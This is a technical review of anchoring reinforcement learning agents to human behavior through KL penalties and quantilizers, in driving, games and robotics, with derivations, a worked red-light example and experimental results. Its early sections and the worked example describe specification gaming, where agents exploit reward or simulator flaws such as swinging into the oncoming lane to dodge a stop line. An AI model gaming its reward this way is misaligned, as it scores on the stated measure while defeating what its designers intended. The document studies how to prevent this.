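# Anchoring Reinforcement Learning to Human Demonstrations in Games, Driving and Robotics

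## Demonstrations, rewards and the penalty that joins them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts toward the actions that bring in more reward. Training changes the agent's policy, a rule that gives a probability to each available action in every situation. A policy can also come from people. If a model is fitted to predict the choices that human players or drivers made in a large number of recorded situations, that model is itself a policy. Anchoring combines the two methods by training the agent to earn reward while penalizing it for straying from a model of human behavior. Researchers have tried this in StarCraft, Diplomacy, chess, driving simulators and robotics, usually because each method alone has failings that the other can correct.

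### Why neither half is enough

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, give a simulated car +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for hitting something or leaving the road, and nothing otherwise. They point out that an agent trained only on this reward may well learn to arrive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. The reward omits rules against these behaviors because every human driver takes such rules for granted.

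A better reward can still leave loopholes. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents to drive on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without human driving data. Their reward had eight terms, including a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light. But the simulator drew that line only across the lane entering the intersection, so the agent learned to swing into the oncoming lane, pass the end of the line and run the red light without a penalty. The team reviewed 110 red-light violations on a standard driving benchmark and attributed about 16% to this trick and the rest to a mismatch between the benchmark's rule and their own. Gigaflow, an earlier system whose reward they believe was very similar, had hardly any red-light violations, so it is hard to predict which loopholes an agent will find.

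Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses the general term "specification gaming" for this. The agent scores highly on the explicit reward but does poorly at what the designer wanted. His examples include a boat-racing agent that kept circling to collect the same bonus instead of finishing the race, and simulated walkers that grew large legs and fell over, which moved them forward quickly but only once.

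Behavior cloning, the standard way of copying people, is supervised learning on pairs of a recorded situation and the action a person took in it. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the recorded actions. A cloned driver will rarely set off in reverse, since the people in the data rarely did. However, cloned policies tend to drift. A small steering error puts the car in a position slightly unlike anything in the recordings, where the model predicts a little less accurately and makes a larger error. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, argue that more recordings alone will not fix this, because good human drivers seldom get into the states from which a car has to recover. In one of their examples, a cloned policy starts near the road edge, steers back too little and leaves the road. In another, it holds its course behind a braking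 car and hits it.

Those are two chosen scenes, but Rowe and colleagues also measured the difference in closed-loop tests, where the agent's actions determine the situations it meets next. On HUGSIM, a simulator reconstructed from real street scenes, a cloned planner that outputs a single path scored 20.7. The same network scored 33.2 after training in simulation with no human paths to copy. With a stronger planner that chooses among 64 candidate paths, the scores were closer, at 35.7 for cloning and 38.5 for training in simulation. Drift therefore lowers the performance of cloned planners, but how much depends a good deal on the planner.

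### Exploits, alien conventions and improvements

An agent can depart from human behavior without doing anything wrong, and when it does do something wrong, the fault can be of different kinds.

Dodging around the stop line is an exploit, meaning behavior that earns the stated reward through a flaw in the reward or the simulator but doesn't do what the designer intended. Better rules or a better simulator would remove the incentive.

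An alien convention is behavior that works among copies of an agent but not with people. It arises from self-play, training in which the other players or drivers are copies of the agent. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters in which one car approached on a main road and another came from a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither slowed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines from the agents changed the outcome in only one encounter. The cars had a working system of priority, but it was different from the one in the traffic code. If a human is driving on the main road, an agent on the side road may pull out in front of someone who does not brake. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about a four-way stop,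 where a self-driving car has to follow the human convention whatever solution it reached with its copies. Self-play tests cannot reveal the problem. A common, inexpensive substitute for real people is log replay, a simulation in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react.

There is also legitimate improvement, behavior that no demonstrator showed and that serves the designer's aim better. The best-known candidate comes from AlphaGo, a Go program that Google DeepMind first trained on thousands of expert games and then had play against versions of itself. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which it won 4–1, AlphaGo played move 37. Its developers estimated that a human would choose that move one time in 10,000; History of Information reproduces their statement. They gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in game four, the only game he won,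 so humans can also play moves this unlikely.

An anchor depends only on how probable an action is under the model of human behavior, so it cannot distinguish a brilliant move from a dodge around a stop line when the two are equally probable. Only the reward can distinguish them, and the reward is already in doubt.

### The penalty and its solution

Write π for the agent's policy and τ for the reference policy, the model of human behavior that the agent has to stay near. Designers usually freeze τ before reinforcement learning begins. The usual measure of the distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

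KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / τ(a) ), summed over all actions a.

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for an action to the human probability, averaged over the actions the agent takes. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. An agent that always takes an action people choose 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.1. If it always takes a one-in-a-thousand action, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. If people never take the action, so that τ(a) = 0, the divergence is infinite. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) note in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that, for continuous actions such as joint movements, the divergence similarly grows without limit as the spread of the reference policy shrinks toward a single point.

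The order of the two policies matters. KL(π‖τ), the reverse KL, punishes the agent for actions that the reference policy finds improbable, while forward KL, KL(τ‖π), punishes it for giving up actions that the reference policy takes. With the reverse form, the agent's objective for a single decision is the one that Jacob and colleagues write down for games:

expected reward − λ · KL(π‖τ).

The number λ is the anchor strength (some papers write α or β). The larger it is, the closer the agent stays to human behavior and the less freely it can pursue reward. Lowering λ as training proceeds is called annealing.

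This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Define a candidate policy

π\*(a) = τ(a) · exp( r(a)/λ ) / Z,

where r(a) is the reward for action a and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Take logarithms and rearrange, and the reward becomes r(a) = λ · log( π\*(a)/τ(a) ) + λ · log Z. Put this expression for r(a) into the objective. The terms in τ cancel, which leaves

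λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π\*).

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is π = π\*. The optimal agent therefore multiplies each human probability by exp(r(a)/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

It helps to compare two actions, a and b. The agent's odds between them are the human odds times exp( (r(a) − r(b))/λ ). If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the human odds survive untouched, a property that Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out in work on language models. Consider a car that could keep left or right with equal success. Any positive λ, however small, then preserves the human habit. An exploit is harder to hold back, because there the penalty has to outweigh a difference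 in reward. (Nor is the tie guaranteed to last. Once all the other cars in self-play keep left, keeping right means crashing.)

When a task involves many decisions, as most do, long-run value replaces r. In Rudner and colleagues' formulation, the agent receives reward minus penalty at every step, with later steps discounted. The value of an action, usually written Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted total of everything expected afterwards, including future penalties. The solution has the same form as before, with the probability of an action in a given situation proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). The agent is therefore penalized at every step for a deviation it has to keep repeating, but only once for an odd move that leads to a long run of ordinary-looking, well-rewarded ones.

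### A worked example

Suppose a car is approaching a red light, in an example with invented numbers. People wait 90% of the time, for a reward of 0. In 9.9% of cases they turn into a legal side street that saves some time, for a reward of 1. One time in a thousand they swing into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, for a reward of 10 because of the flaw in the simulator. The table gives the optimal policy at three anchor strengths. The last column shows the result of a different rule, the quantilizer, explained below.

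| Action | Reward | Human | λ = 5 | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 90% | 87.5% | 74.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Side street | 1 | 9.9% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 1.2% | 99% |
| Dodge the line | 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 12.2% | 95.0% | 1% |

At λ = 1 the anchor barely restrains the agent, which dodges the line about 95% of the time, some 950 times as often as people do. At λ = 2 it dodges 12% of the time, and at λ = 5, 0.7%. The penalty discourages a rare exploit without forbidding it. Always dodging would incur a penalty of 6.9 times λ, which is less than the reward of 10 at λ = 1 but more than it at λ = 2. The agent's behavior changes abruptly as λ increases, and the λ at which it changes depends on the size of the reward. If the reward for the exploit were 50 instead of 10, the agent at λ = 5 would again dodge about 96% of the time. A designer who doesn't know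 the reward from an undiscovered exploit can't tell from the formula which λ is safe.

The designer would also like to see more of the side street, but at the λ that suppresses the exploit, the side street's share rises only from 9.9% to 11.8%. The same λ applies to both options, and at that strength the penalty allows only a small increase for a gain of 1.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer instead ranks actions by reward, keeps the best fraction q of human behavior, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the human probabilities. With q = 0.1 in the example, the dodge (0.1% of human choices) and the side street (9.9%) make up the best tenth, so the agent takes the dodge 1% of the time and the side street 99%.

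The rule cannot give the dodge more than 1%. It divides the human probability of each kept action by q (an action that straddles the cut-off gets less) and sets all others to zero, so no action can exceed 1/q times its human probability. The size of the reward affects only the ranking, so the dodge still gets 1% whether the flaw gives a reward of 50 or a million.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) briefly describes. She wanted agents that could still find useful new plans but would be less prone than outright maximizers to strange, unanticipated shortcuts.

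The cap on probabilities also caps average harm. If each action does some damage that the reward leaves out, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does on average at most ten times the damage that people do, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. According to Carey, this guarantee is useful only if there is a limit on how far the reward can undervalue an action, and it suits rewards that err by overrating actions, as the stop-line reward does. If the error can be arbitrarily large in either direction, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee.

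MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, a driving policy in the Tartu simulator makes a decision every tenth of a second, so a 1% chance per decision would mean one dodge every ten seconds for as long as the opportunity lasted. To address this, Carey ranked whole episodes by their reward and cloned only the best. He tried this on three simple games in which the stated reward differed from the true score. Reinforcement learning alone gamed the reward in all three, and the quantilizers achieved better true scores each time. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation at controlling a simulated hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a hill-climbing car task and on video pinball, the only one of the three games where the theoretical guarantee applied.

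## Deciding what the anchor is for

Designers penalize an agent for departing from a reference policy for several reasons, and preventing exploits is only one of them. The formula hardly changes with the reason, but the reason determines whose behavior the reference policy should copy, how strong the penalty should be and whether the designer can ever remove it. It also affects what designers can conclude from a good result. If an agent stops cheating after a penalty is added, the penalty may have outweighed the reward for cheating, or it may have preserved a skill that training would otherwise have erased, giving the agent a better option than cheating.

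### What the penalty can be for

Reinforcement learning is often used to fine-tune a cloned policy. The clone may have skills that the agent will need later but that earn no reward yet, and training can erase them. Penalizing the agent for departing from the clone preserves those skills until then. Once a skill earns reward, the reward should be enough to maintain it, and the designer can remove the penalty. For this purpose, the demonstrator can be a competent bot instead of a person.

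An anchor can also guide exploration. An agent that has not yet found any reward has no basis for preferring one action to another, so designers commonly add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping its actions random. Rudner and colleagues point out that this bonus is (up to a constant) a KL penalty with a reference policy that gives every action the same probability. A human reference policy instead makes the agent try what people would try, which matters a great deal when rewards are far apart. To get one log in the video game Minecraft, a player facing a tree has to attack it 60 times in a row. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) put a random policy's chance of doing so at one in 2^60, or about one in a quintillion. OpenAI gave the same reason for preferring human behavior to random actions when it presented that work, and the developers of AlphaStar,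 a StarCraft agent, wanted human data for exploration and for diversity of strategies. The designer can remove this kind of penalty once the agent has found the rewards. Until then, the penalty can also hinder exploration wherever the reference policy is confident, and Rudner and colleagues found that cloned policies can be most confident in situations that no demonstrator ever visited.

Keeping the agent compatible with people is a more lasting purpose. Jacob and colleagues distinguish a prior, which helps a search find good moves, from an anchor that is "desirable in and of itself". For compatibility, the demonstrators have to resemble the people the agent will meet, so a reference policy learned from British drivers would suit French roads poorly. It is safest to keep the penalty for as long as the agent deals with people, although a convention such as keeping right may survive without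 the penalty once every copy of the agent follows it.

When the anchor is meant to suppress exploits, the penalty substitutes for rules missing from the reward. Without it, the agent can again gain reward by exploiting those gaps, so the penalty has to stay until someone fixes the reward or the simulator. It also has to outweigh the extra reward from the exploit, and it will not work if the demonstrators used the exploit.

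An anchor also helps in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. The agent estimates the long-run value of each action from those recordings, but its estimates for actions that nobody took are guesswork. If it picks the action with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Staying near the recorded behavior limits it to actions whose estimates are supported by data. Rudner and colleagues name BRAC and AWAC among the methods whose objectives include a KL term, explicitly or implicitly. Overestimated actions resemble exploits, but the error is in the agent's own estimate, and experience can correct it. The designer can therefore loosen the penalty once the agent can act and collect its own data.

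### Why late skills disappear first

The case for retention rests on an account of forgetting from *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024). The paper divides a task into situations near the start, which the agent visits constantly, and later situations, which it reaches only after mastering the early ones. Early in fine-tuning, nearly all of the agent's experience comes from the start of the task. Because a neural network uses the same parameters for both kinds of situation, each update that improves the agent's early behavior can also change its later behavior. The agent isn't yet reaching the later situations, so the damage doesn't reduce its reward and goes uncorrected, and the agent has lost the skill by the time it gets there.

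One of their toy examples has only two parameters. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home, with a reward of +1 for each step in the correct direction and −1 for each step in the wrong one. It observes a single number o, which is −c on the way out and +c on the way back, and its probability of stepping right is

σ(w·o + b),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent has learned only the return trip. It may have a strongly negative b, which sends it left whatever it observes. Or it may have a strongly negative w, which sends it left on the way back and, conveniently, right on the way out. When c is small, training favors the solution that relies on b.

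Fine-tuning on the whole task then begins with the outward trip, where the agent has to learn to go right. Training raises b, which also applies on the way back. If the apple is far away, the agent seldom reaches it, so b keeps rising with little to bring it down. In the team's runs, forgetting was worse when the apple was further away and when c was smaller.

Clones can get into this position in two ways. Some were never trained on the beginning of the task, which Wołczyk and colleagues call a state coverage gap. Others have roughly learned the whole task but rarely get far because their small errors add up, which is called an imperfect cloning gap. Clones of human players are likely to have the second problem, since it comes from the drift that affects behavior cloning generally.

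### Video PreTraining in Minecraft

Baker and colleagues wanted an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new Minecraft world. They collected about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing. The videos did not include the players' key presses and mouse movements, so the team trained a model to infer them, using fewer than 2,000 hours of play in which these inputs had been recorded. They trained the agent to imitate the play in the labeled videos, then in a narrower set about the early game, before starting reinforcement learning. The agent earned reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe, including logs, planks, stone tools, smelted iron and diamonds.

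The penalty ρ·KL(τ‖π) replaced the entropy bonus. It used the forward KL direction, where τ was a frozen copy of the clone and ρ was the anchor strength. The clone had trained on videos of people smelting iron and might have had some ability to do it, but it never got far enough in a game to use that ability. The team intended the penalty to preserve such latent skills until the agent had explored far enough to collect the materials for them.

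With the penalty, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%. Without the penalty, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 of the roughly 1.4 million episodes. It obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items the clone could already get before reinforcement learning began.

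Baker and colleagues consider forgetting the likely cause, which fits the results because the agent kept the skills that earned reward from the start but never acquired the next ones. But removing the penalty had other effects too. The penalty limits how far one update can move the policy, and at the standard learning rate the agent without it did not even learn to collect logs. The team tried five rates and reported the best result, which came from a rate about a seventh of the standard one. The penalty also guides exploration, and their list of settings shows no entropy bonus in its place. Each result comes from a single training run. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty mattered in Minecraft, but weaker evidence that it mattered because it prevented forgetting.

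A penalty can preserve only skills that the reference policy already has. When the team skipped behavioral cloning on early-game videos, the agent learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never learned to smelt, probably because the model cloned from the broader set of videos was too unlikely to smelt even when it had the materials.

### NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a robot arm

Wołczyk and colleagues compared several ways of preserving a skill, so their evidence is more informative about the cause. Rehearsal applies the loss KL(τ‖π) in stored situations from the original training, while kickstarting applies it in situations the agent currently visits. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most to the original policy, rather than changes in actions.

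Their largest test was NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels each run and rewards the agent with points. The starting policy was a clone of AutoAscend, a rule-based bot, so the skills to be retained did not come from human demonstrators.

| Agent | Average NetHack score |
|---|---|
| Clone, before reinforcement learning | 5,218 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 |
| Fine-tuned clone, no protection | 647 |
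| Fine-tuned with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuned with rehearsal | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuned with kickstarting | 10,588 |

The clone lost almost nine-tenths of its score when it was fine-tuned without protection, and it ended up scoring lower than an agent trained from scratch. It hardly ever left the first level. With kickstarting, the same clone doubled its score and also improved on other measures, such as gold collected and depth reached.

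The other two tests had a state coverage gap by design. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of linked rooms full of traps, the team trained an agent from Room 7 onward and then fine-tuned it on the whole game. Its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level. Rehearsal kept the success rate stable and raised the overall score.

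In the four-stage simulated robot task, an arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall. At the start, the agent had fully mastered the last two stages. Unprotected fine-tuning was barely better than training from scratch, while the agent with rehearsal completed all four stages 80% of the time. Even 100 stored samples preserved good performance, though with a larger initial drop.

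Wołczyk and colleagues also varied how many unfamiliar stages came before the known ones. They measured how much faster the agent learned than one starting from scratch, on a scale where 0 means no advantage and 1 is the maximum. For pushing an object around a wall, the unprotected agent scored 0.18 with one unfamiliar stage beforehand and 0.00 with four, though the error bars are wide. With rehearsal, the agent scored 0.93 and 0.97. When the team moved the two known stages to the front, forgetting disappeared, and unprotected fine-tuning did as well as the protected versions, sometimes slightly better. If the benefit of protection had come from a general stabilizing effect, it should have survived the change of order.

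Kickstarting, the best method in NetHack, failed completely in the other two tests. It holds the agent to the original policy in the situations the agent is visiting, and the original policy did not produce useful actions at the start of those tasks. The situations in which a penalty applies can therefore matter more than the type of penalty. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction when it sorts fine-tuning methods by whether they keep the agent stable around the original policy, keep it stable around the original data, or leave it freer to change.

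### Newer evidence on forgetting

Rehearsal needs the original demonstrations. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) tests discarding them but keeping the cloning objective during reinforcement learning, so that the agent clones only newly collected data. In two methods with flow-based policies, which generate an action by gradually transforming random noise, the error in predicting the original actions jumped within the first 100,000 steps. The agent's behavior also narrowed to a small part of the environment. Switching the cloning off preserved the original behavior. This shows that a copy which keeps learning from the agent is a poor anchor, and it supports the usual practice of freezing τ. It is not evidence against rehearsal, which uses the original demonstrations.

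The evidence on forgetting is less clear for large pretrained models. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning made language models forget less than supervised fine-tuning did, with equal or better performance on the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, report the same advantage and also tested robot models. In their experiments, the amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original policies on the new task, and reinforcement learning tended to find solutions with a small divergence even though the training objective did not require it. These results help explain why a KL penalty would protect old skills, and they suggest that some agents need less protection than the NetHack result implies. But both studies compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement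 learning could still cause substantial forgetting.

In robotics, this matters most for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) takes the view stated in its title. But *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats forgetting as a major difficulty for these models, though one that designers can reduce by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Wołczyk and colleagues tested neither that technique nor models with over a billion parameters. It is worth measuring how much a large robot model forgets during fine-tuning before assuming that it needs an anchor.

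### Retention that looks like suppression

Suppose an anchored agent behaves well and an unanchored one uses a loophole. The obvious conclusion is that the penalty suppressed the exploit, but retention could produce the same result:

1. Both agents begin as the same clone, which already has the skill that the designer wants.
2. Without the penalty, fine-tuning erases the skill before it has earned any reward.
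3. The unanchored agent settles for whatever still pays, and the loophole may be the easiest thing left to find.
4. In the anchored agent the skill survives and earns more than the loophole, so the agent has no use for the loophole.

On this account the penalty never had to outweigh the exploit. It only had to last until the skill began to pay.

The second premise is well supported, but only for skills the agent needs late. A driving agent has to stay in its lane from the first second, so it should have little chance to forget how. The third premise is plausible but has less evidence, since the unprotected NetHack agents played badly rather than discovering clever ways to score.

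The argument depends most on the fourth premise. It fails whenever the exploit earns more reward than the intended behavior, as in the invented red-light example, where an agent with every driving skill intact would still have reason to avoid the stop line. The premise does hold for shortcuts that bring reward now but lose more of it later. Baker and colleagues describe one in Minecraft, where the quickest way to earn reward for cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent needs that table to make a stone pickaxe. An agent that still knows how to make the pickaxe has a chance to discover that the shortcut earns less overall.

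The agent may have given up some of the skills that researchers describe as forgotten because another strategy earned more reward. The penalty would then have worked by blocking that strategy. This may have happened in NetHack, where some levels are Sokoban puzzles in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Solving them brings no immediate points but unlocks equipment that helps later. The unprotected agent lost this skill, and Wołczyk and colleagues say that it was pursuing strategies with a better short-term return.

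Other details of the same experiment support forgetting as the explanation. The unprotected agent reached an average dungeon depth of 1.02, so it is very unlikely to have learned on the Sokoban levels that pushing boxes is not worthwhile. Kickstarting also had trouble preserving the skill. Rehearsal preserved it, and only rehearsal included Sokoban situations from the beginning.

Both teams used forward KL, which is a further reason to doubt that suppression explains these results. An agent that exploits a loophole half the time and otherwise acts exactly as people do has a forward KL of about 0.69, however rare the exploit is among people. Its reverse KL is about 2.8 if people use the exploit one time in a thousand and about 6.2 if they use it one time in a million. Forward KL mainly ensures that the agent keeps doing what the demonstrators did, which suits retention. A designer who wants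 to suppress rare exploits has good reason to choose reverse KL.

### Experiments that would separate the two

Retention and suppression lead to different predictions, provided that the researcher records the stated reward separately from what the designer wanted.

| Change to the experiment | If the penalty works by retention | If it works by suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Train the clone without the penalty | The stated reward falls or stalls | The stated reward rises, while the designer's aim suffers |
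| Replace the penalty with rehearsal of demonstrations | Works about as well, if the demonstrations cover the skill | The exploit returns in situations that the demonstrations do not cover |
| Remove the penalty once the skill earns reward | The good behavior continues | The exploit returns |
| Use the penalty on an agent trained from scratch | Little benefit, since there is no skill to lose | The penalty still reduces the exploit |
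| Put the skill at the start of the task | The benefit disappears | The benefit remains |
| Close the loophole and train without the penalty | The agent still does badly | The agent does well |

The published results match the retention column on the first prediction. Without protection, the stated reward collapsed in NetHack and stalled in Minecraft, whereas a successful exploit would have raised it. The change of order in the robot task also matches that column. Rehearsal did somewhat worse than kickstarting in NetHack and far better in the other two tests, but coverage of the relevant situations accounts for both results. These tasks had no known loophole, so the results don't show that penalties cannot suppress exploits.

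The experiment with an agent trained from scratch is less decisive than it looks, because a penalty can also teach the agent or guide its exploration. Wołczyk and colleagues list earlier NetHack agents that started from scratch and scored 2,090 with kickstarting and 2,809 with rehearsal, while their own agent scored 776 without either. The comparison is loose because the runs come from different papers. The earlier agents had no skills to forget, and they gained stated reward, which points to teaching or better exploration. The same caution applies to self-play driving agents trained from scratch with an anchor. Retention cannot explain their good behavior, but to attribute it to suppression, a researcher would have to show that the unanchored agent earned at least as much stated reward by driving badly.

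Removing the penalty is the most useful test in practice, since it bears directly on whether the designer needs it. Baker and colleagues only weakened the penalty, reducing its strength by a fixed factor after each of roughly 4,000 iterations, from 0.2 to about 0.027. They chose a declining penalty so that the agent could eventually maximize the reward, even if that took it far from human behavior. This is an advantage when the anchor is meant for retention, but if the reward has a loophole, the declining penalty eventually lets the agent exploit it.

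If an exploit returned, that would be strong evidence that the penalty had been suppressing it. Seeing no exploit would be weaker evidence that the penalty was unnecessary, because the agent may have settled into good habits and stopped trying the actions that would reveal the loophole. The researcher would need to continue training for a long time without the penalty, preferably with some added randomness, before concluding that it was safe to remove.

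## Fitting the human reference policy

The reference policy τ is an estimate of what people do. To build it, designers choose whose behavior to copy, work out which actions those people took, translate the actions into the agent's controls, fit a model and test it. Training then uses τ's probabilities as if they were the human ones, so a mistake at any of these steps carries over into the penalty that anchors the agent to τ.

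### Choosing demonstrators

Several anchored driving agents learn from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic scenes that Waymo's cars recorded with their sensors. Each scene contains the paths of many road users, but Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, imitated only the recording car because the positions of the surrounding vehicles are noisier. A policy cloned from the recording cars reached its goal 73% of the time when it controlled those cars, while one cloned from randomly chosen vehicles did so about half the time.

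Cornelisse and colleagues later made the same choice. They add that an expert drove the recording car, while there is no guarantee that the people around it drove well. This choice narrows the sample, so an agent anchored to professionals in test cars may not match the ordinary traffic it is supposed to fit into. Game developers make a similar tradeoff when they keep only the replays of strong players.

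### Recovering the actions

Waymo's logs record where each car went, not how far the driver turned the wheel. Baker and colleagues had the same problem with Minecraft videos and trained a model to infer the key presses. For driving, geometry is enough. If a car is at (x, y) with heading ψ, and a tenth of a second later it is at (x′, y′) with heading ψ′, then

forward movement = cos ψ · (x′ − x) + sin ψ · (y′ − y)

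sideways movement = −sin ψ · (x′ − x) + cos ψ · (y′ − y)

turn = ψ′ − ψ.

Small errors in position cause large errors in the actions inferred from them. If two positions are a tenth of a second apart, a 10 cm error in one of them changes the implied speed by 1 meter per second.

The recovered actions also have to fit the agent's action space, because a KL divergence compares two distributions over the same set of actions. If the agent picks from a fixed list, the designer rounds each human action to the nearest entry. To check for errors from recovery or rounding, the designer can feed the resulting actions back into the simulator and see whether the car follows its recorded path. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used a grid of 21 accelerations by 31 steering angles. When they replayed the drivers' actions on that grid, the car reached its goal only 78% of the time and went off the road in more than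 12% of cases. They treat this as the upper limit for any clone that uses the grid.

Cornelisse and colleagues ran the check with and without rounding, which separates the two errors. Without rounding, the replayed cars stayed within about a millimeter of the recorded path on average. Rounding each of the three movements to one of 512 values raised the average error to just under 10 cm and the share of cars leaving the road from 0.8% to 1.2%, but every car still completed its route.

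The clone's observations need the same care as its actions. Cornelisse and colleagues placed each car directly at its recorded positions in the simulator and saved what the agent would have observed at every step. They did not let the car drive between positions, because rounding errors could then build up. *SPACeR* (2025), a method for anchoring self-play drivers to a large pretrained model, deliberately gives the reference policy a fuller view of the scene than the agent has. This can make the reference more accurate, but if the reference brakes for something the agent cannot see, the agent receives a penalty it cannot avoid.

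### Fitting and testing the model

Maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting the clone, chooses the network parameters that minimize

−Σ log τ(a | o),

summed over the recorded pairs of an observation o and an action a. The loss is large whenever the clone gives a low probability to something a person did. With little data, a network can memorize its examples and become far too sure of itself on new ones. The smallest clone that Cornelisse and colleagues trained, on ten minutes of driving, had an average loss of 15.7 on held-out scenes, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in six million for the recorded action. With 30 hours of driving the loss was 1.27, a typical probability of better than one in four.

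The standard protection against overfitting is to stop training when performance on held-out data no longer improves. The paper describes its stopping rule once in terms of loss and once in terms of accuracy. Accuracy depends only on the action the clone ranks first, so it can hold steady while the clone grows overconfident and the loss rises. An anchor uses the clone's whole distribution, so loss is the better measure for deciding when to stop.

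Neither measure shows how well the clone drives in closed loop. The table compares these clones' predictions with their closed-loop success rate, which is the share of runs in which a car reached its goal without hitting anything or leaving the road.

| Human driving | Exact action predicted | Within five bins | Success with all cars cloned | Success among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 23.4% | 72.4% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
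| 30 minutes | 36.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% | 37.1% |
| 3 hours | 48.2% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 53.8% |
| 30 hours | 52.8% | 94.9% | 68.5% | 66.6% |

Increasing the data from three hours to 30 improved exact prediction accuracy by less than five percentage points, but raised the success rate by 18 points when all cars used the cloned policy. The looser measure, which counts a prediction as correct if it lands within five bins of the recorded action, reflects even less of this improvement. It is also hard to interpret because the paper gives bin counts of 51, 256 and 512 in different places. Five bins of forward movement would be about 7 cm per step with 512 bins and about 70 cm with 51.

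The gap was wider for Cornelisse and Vinitsky's clone. It predicted 97–99% of actions correctly, apparently on the demonstrations it had trained on, yet reached only about half of its goals in closed loop, even in the same 200 scenes. Some of this shortfall came from drift and from having the clone control vehicles other than the recording cars. Later driving results show that a clone that drives this badly can still be a useful anchor, because the agent also learns from reward. Poor closed-loop results are a reason for caution, but they don't prove that a clone will be a poor anchor, since they reflect situations that the clone's own mistakes lead to, and the agent will encounter others.

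### Penalties in places no human went

Cornelisse and colleagues compute the KL penalty in the situations the agent visits during training, not in the recorded ones. The agent starts by driving randomly and takes 20 billion steps, while thirty minutes of human driving at ten decisions a second contains 18,000 decisions. The agent therefore makes about a million decisions for every recorded one, many of them in positions that no sensible driver would get into. The reference network still produces a probability for every action in those positions, but these probabilities are extrapolated from the recorded driving.

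When it extrapolates, an overconfident cloned policy can pull the agent toward an arbitrary action, while one that spreads probability over too many actions can let the agent do things that no demonstrator would have done.

### When the clone is too confident

Rudner and colleagues studied overconfidence in agents with continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints. Their clones predict a bell curve for each action, with a mean μ and a spread σ that both depend on the situation. Maximum likelihood scores the curve only in recorded situations, so a network of limited capacity uses that capacity to fit those, and nothing in the loss keeps the curve wide elsewhere. In a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door, the variance (σ²) was small along the demonstrations and nearly zero away from them, where it should have been larger. The variance kept shrinking as cloning continued.

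The effect on the penalty follows from the formula for two bell curves:

KL(π‖τ) = log(σ_τ/σ_π) + (σ_π² + (μ_π − μ_τ)²) / (2σ_τ²) − ½.

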